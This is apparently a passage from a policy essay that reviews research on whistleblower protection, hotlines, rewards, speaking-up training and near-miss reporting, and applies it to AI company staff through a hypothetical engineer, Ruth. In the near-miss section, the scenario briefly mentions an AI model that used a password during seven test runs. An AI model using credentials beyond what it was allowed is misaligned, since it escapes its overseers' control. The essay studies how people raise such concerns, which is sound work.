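Outsiders may soon learn a little about how staff use the new channels. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. EU countries must tell the Commission each year how many whistleblower reports their authorities received and what came of them, if those figures are available centrally. Neither requirement covers concerns that companies handle internally, and nobody can tell from the number of reports whether legal protection led anyone to speak up who would otherwise have stayed silent. Researchers have studied that question more directly in other industries.

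## Trials of protection, hotlines, rewards and training in other industries

American states have changed their rules on dismissal and unemployment pay at different times, so economists can check whether workers complained more, or got hurt less, where they became less likely to lose their jobs or lost less income when they did. Much of this research concerns the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Employees prompt more than half of its inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

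### Making dismissal rarer or less costly

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce what a worker loses if dismissed but don't change how dangerous the workplace is. After the increases, employees sent the regulator more safety complaints. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests the extra complaints were not false alarms. States may have raised benefits while other things were also changing. But the effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, and a reduced fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than most alternatives.

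Most American employers can dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. From the 1970s, courts in one state after another made an exception, barring employers from firing workers for claiming injury compensation and, later, for whistleblowing. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (2022), Johnson, Schwab and Koval compared injury rates across states as the exception spread. Injuries and illnesses fell by 11–13%, starting the year after a state adopted it. The researchers credit the exception with about a seventh of the 41% fall in US fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994.

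The main difficulty is that the exception protected both whistleblowers and workers who claimed compensation for injuries. Compensation claims make injuries more expensive for the employer but don't warn anyone about a danger, so Johnson and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from whistleblowers.

They found less consistent benefits from protections passed by state legislatures. These laws reduced injuries more where employers faced large penalties for breaking them. Under the courts' exception, a dismissed worker could sue for punitive damages, whereas an employer who breaks the anti-retaliation rule in OSHA's founding law pays no fine. In a 1990 government report, fewer than 10% of OSHA's inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear. The effect of the new AI whistleblower laws may likewise depend on how much a company expects to pay for retaliating.

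The exception reduced injuries much more at unionised employers, and less in states whose laws weakened unions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that unions tell members about their rights and help them file claims. An engineer may similarly benefit more from a legal right if she has colleagues who know how to use it.

### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. They found that companies with more active reporting systems faced fewer serious lawsuits and government fines, although managers might see a rise in reports as a sign of trouble.

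NAVEX Global (2018) published earlier figures from the same research. The researchers measured hotline use by the number of reports, how much detail employees gave and how often managers opened the reports, so a company that installed a hotline but never read the reports would score low. An increase of one standard deviation in use, roughly the step from an average company to one that uses its hotline more than five in six companies do, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Companies with higher use didn't have more reports to outside authorities.

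In a summary of their work, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch interpret a high number of reports as a sign that management is trying to address problems early. This is plausible, but it weakens the case for hotlines, because managers who already listen to their staff would probably receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits even if the hotline did nothing. The researchers did not assign hotlines to companies at random, and NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotlines.

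### Paying people to report

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10% and the financial regulator 7%.

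Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the rewards often apply because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too. For example, a billing clerk may be well placed to notice a false bill. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for some differences between industries, but they could only count frauds that somebody had exposed.

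Successful claimants in Dyck and colleagues' sample received $46.7 million on average. Yet 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in a 2002 law on corporate fraud had any effect.

Court rulings that raised whistleblower rewards offer a cleaner test of the rewards' effect than a comparison between industries. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that people filed more lawsuits after such rulings. The government joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in a settlement, so the money didn't just attract hopeless claims. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by the same researchers, followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers and put the expected award at about $140,000.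 More than a third of the whistleblowers had lost their jobs.

### When a reward stops working

Some psychologists worry that money can displace a person's moral reasons for reporting. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this with 471 participants at a Californian university. Some of them formed firms of one manager and two employees. The manager could double the firm's shared earnings by breaking the law, at the expense of six other participants who played the public. Each of the 206 employees decided in advance whether to report the manager if the manager broke the law.

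Reporting cost the employee $2.50. In some sessions, whistleblowers received a $5 reward, which left them $2.50 better off. The researchers varied whether members of the public knew that the manager's crime had cost them money, and whether members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| Condition | Reported without a reward | Reported with a reward |
|---|---|---|
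| Harm hidden, no faces | 19% | 59% |
| Harm hidden, faces | 9% | 40% |
| Harm visible, no faces | 23% | 21% |
| Harm visible, faces | 18% | 57% |

The reward had a large effect in three of the four conditions and no effect in the fourth, where the public could see the harm but couldn't respond. Butler and colleagues speculate that employees there already had a moral reason to report, and that the money displaced it. They didn't design the experiment to test this, and each percentage comes from only about 26 people.

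On average, the chance of receiving a face from the public made employees less willing to report when the harm was hidden from the public and more willing when it was visible. Ruth's position is closer to the hidden case, because nobody outside the company has felt any effect from her seven bad runs. She might reasonably expect to look like a troublemaker.

*The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used experimental surveys of more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards with protection from retaliation, a duty to report, and fines for staying silent. It concluded that money can be unnecessary or harmful when people already find the misconduct morally outrageous, and matters more when they don't. In an experiment described in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, financial incentives also discouraged reporting in some contexts. These results come from imagined cases or small stakes, and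 the False Claims Act studies suggest that large rewards bring more people forward overall.

Research by Ronghuo Zheng, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, suggests that very large rewards can discourage internal communication and delay repairs. If Ruth could earn millions by going to a regulator, she and her manager might be slower to discuss a fault with each other.

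A company can also tell people that reporting is part of the job. In a laboratory experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that just telling people to report misconduct made them more likely to do so. Rewards also increased reporting, and fines for silence increased it most. But before an engineer could be fined, someone would have to prove that she recognised the danger, and the threat of a fine might discourage her from checking the logs closely.

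### Concern for the public and loyalty to colleagues

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) uses a 2010 survey with responses from 42,020 US federal employees. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act, 1,312 didn't report it, and 601 told only friends, family, co-workers or someone they didn't specify.

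The researchers used 14 measures to compare those who had reported with those who hadn't. Concern for others was the best predictor of reporting. Across both groups, 57% had reported. All else equal, one more point on the five-point scale for concern would raise that to about 64%. One more point of doubt about the proof or seriousness of the problem, on a four-point scale, would lower it to about 53%. People who worried more about harming their organisation or their relationships with co-workers were also less likely to have reported.

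Fear of reprisal predicted what people said they would do in future, but not what they had done. This seems to contradict the finding on unemployment benefits, but several facts may reconcile the two. Federal employees are hard to dismiss. The survey also measured fear after the event, and someone punished for reporting would probably be more afraid by then, which would hide the effect of fear on the original decision. Finally, employees who said anonymity and protection mattered a lot to them were less likely to have reported.

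The timing also weakens the result on moral concern, because people who have reported something may come to see themselves as public-spirited. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) provides some experimental support for that result. Participants prompted to value fairness over loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour, and in one case did so more often in an online marketplace. The federal survey is still loosely comparable to AI at best, since 60% of the problems were waste and only 4% were dangers to public health or safety.

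At an AI company, concern for the public may not conflict with loyalty to the employer in the same way. An engineer who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may expect a delay to harm both the public and the company.

Teaching staff about reporting had a narrower effect. Federal employees whose agency had explained their rights and the reporting channels were no more likely to report, but those who did report were more likely to do so within the agency. Employees who understood what the outside watchdogs do tended to report more often. This modestly supports telling AI staff who reads a report and what that person can do with it, as well as that a policy exists.

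### Teaching people to speak up

Hospitals have tried to train junior staff to challenge a senior colleague who is about to make a mistake. Trainees often say they feel more confident afterward. Researchers can test whether they also behave differently by staging a mistake in a simulated operation and seeing who objects.

Daniel Raemer and colleagues tested a workshop on speaking up with 71 practising anaesthetists in a trial published in 2016. They randomly assigned participants to take the workshop either before or after a simulation. The workshop made no significant difference to how participants spoke up. One reason participants gave for holding back was that they were unsure whether there was a problem, and assertiveness training doesn't remove that uncertainty.

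More specific training may work better. In 2009 May Pian-Smith and colleagues taught 40 trainee anaesthetists the two-challenge rule, under which a person who gets no satisfactory answer raises the concern again and then takes it to someone else. The trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively in the next simulated case. But the study had no untrained comparison group, so they may have improved only because they had just practised.

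What the senior person does seems to matter more. In a trial published by Maria Salazar and colleagues in 2014, 55 medical students assisted a surgeon who had earlier been either encouraging or discouraging towards them. The surgeon then made a deliberate mistake. In the encouraged group, 82% of students spoke up, compared with 30% in the discouraged group. That gap is much too large to be due to chance, though the students had known the surgeon only briefly and no patient was at risk.

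In 2020, Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in health care. Results were mixed, and many of the studies relied on self-reports. If an AI company gave all its staff an afternoon's course and then measured their confidence, it would learn little about what they would do two days before a launch. Coaching the managers who receive objections looks more promising.

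### Better teams that reported more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected better teams to make fewer errors, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates. Edmondson suspected that staff in those units were simply more willing to talk about mistakes. A research assistant who didn't know the error rates then visited the units and ranked them by openness. His ranking closely matched the number of errors recorded.

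Edmondson studied only eight units and couldn't count undetected errors, but her explanation is still important for comparing AI teams. If one team flags twelve problems before a launch and another flags two, the team that flagged twelve may have the safer model.

In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from mistakes, for instance by discussing errors and asking for help. Those teams also performed better. Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples in 2017 and found that psychological safety was similarly linked to learning and sharing information. Most of this research is correlational, so success may also make a team feel safer. It also mostly concerns ordinary errors, and admitting those has smaller consequences than postponing a launch.

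### Workers who may stop the job

Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had stop-work authority. On 20 April 2010, a test of the well gave abnormal pressure readings. Crew members discussed the readings, accepted a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that night and killed 11 people. Stop-work authority didn't help because the crew members who saw the readings had convinced themselves that nothing was wrong.

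Even people who recognise a danger may hesitate to stop work. In a 2018 paper, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, David Weber and colleagues studied what helps and hinders workers in stopping unsafe work. As the title suggests, workers who have the right to stop still face pressure to finish. Such research can explain why people don't stop, but it can't show how many accidents the right prevents.

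Toyota makes stopping the assembly line less dramatic by having workers ask for help first. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point.

A similar rule would suit Ruth. On Tuesday she could start a clock that postpones Thursday's launch unless a named reviewer reads her logs and signs a reason for going ahead. She wouldn't have to be certain that the model was dangerous, and her manager couldn't push the launch through by ignoring her. The rule would be harder to apply to a training run, where an hour's delay can waste a lot of expensive computing. Colleagues would also need to use it often enough that starting the clock didn't look like an accusation.

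### Reporting a near miss

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and nearly hit the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The US aviation regulator set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports the following year. Its staff remove identifying details before sharing what they learn. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

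The large number of reports is evidence that people will use a channel they trust, but it doesn't measure how many crashes the channel has prevented. Flying became safer for many reasons, and no comparable country went without such improvements, so there is no control. The reports also don't measure how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to send.

Ruth's seven bad runs are a near miss, since the model used a password without causing any known damage. If engineers at rival companies could read an anonymous description of the runs, they might rerun their own tests. But anonymity would be harder to protect than it is at NASA, which can hide one pilot among many thousands. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so the description of an unusual test might identify the company, or even Ruth, to anyone in the field.

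### What would be different at an AI company

Rewards for exposing fraud come out of the money the government recovers, so an engineer who reports an unsafe release that breaks no law would receive nothing. A fund could instead pay a fixed sum for each useful warning, but someone would have to judge which warnings were useful before anyone had been harmed.

The sums would also have to be much larger. Unemployment benefits of a few hundred dollars a week can change a factory worker's decision but would hardly matter to an engineer with a million dollars in shares. Even the expected $140,000 award under the False Claims Act is about 8% of what Kokotajlo thought his OpenAI equity was worth. The nearest equivalent to higher benefits would be a guarantee that covered lost shares and legal costs, and gave people on work visas time to find another job. Nobody has tested whether such a guarantee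 would lead more AI staff to speak.

A machinist can look for work at hundreds of firms, while someone who trains frontier models has only a few possible employers. Protection would therefore probably matter most to staff those companies aren't competing to hire.

An internal hotline may be less useful for complaints about a company's executives. Butler and colleagues point out that top managers who caused a problem could use an internal channel to cover it up. An engineer who wants to challenge the chief executive's launch decision needs a way to reach directors or outsiders who don't depend on that executive.

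Measures meant to prevent something that has never happened are also much harder to evaluate. Johnson and colleagues could detect a fall of 11–13% because workplace injuries are common, but an AI company can't count the catastrophes it has avoided. It could instead stage faults, as hospitals do. For example, it could tell staff that it runs such drills, occasionally put a bad result into a test report, and let some teams see a colleague object first. If half of the engineers normally flagged the fault, testing about 80 people separately would give a good chance of detecting a rise to 80%.

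Such a drill would measure flagging, though people might behave differently if they knew the launch was real. It would still be closer to Ruth's decision than a survey of how confident engineers feel. The ratings in the table cover evidence from any industry that a measure changes behaviour.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | What would have to hold in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Making retaliation costly for the employer, or dismissal less costly for the worker | Fairly strong for workplace safety, from changes in state rules | Protection covers legal dangers, and compensation covers shares and visas |
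| Internal hotline | Weak to moderate: a large study, but only correlations | Someone independent of the launch reads the reports and can act |
| Rewards | Fairly strong for fraud against the government, mixed in experiments | Someone can value a warning before any damage, and pays enough to matter |
| Duty to report | Weak: laboratory experiments and surveys | The duty is specific, and people don't avoid evidence to escape it |
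| Appeals to the public interest | Weak to moderate: a large survey and some experiments | Staff don't already believe that a fast launch serves the public |
| Speaking-up courses | Weak: more confidence, but little proven change in behaviour | Staff practise on realistic, ambiguous results |
| Managers who invite objections | Moderate for a single simulated task, mostly correlational for teams | Managers stay receptive when a launch is at stake |
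| Stop-work authority | Weak: interviews and accident cases | A doubt is enough to start a pause, and someone must answer it |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Heavy use in aviation, but no controlled test of safety | Rivals share reports, and details don't identify the engineer |
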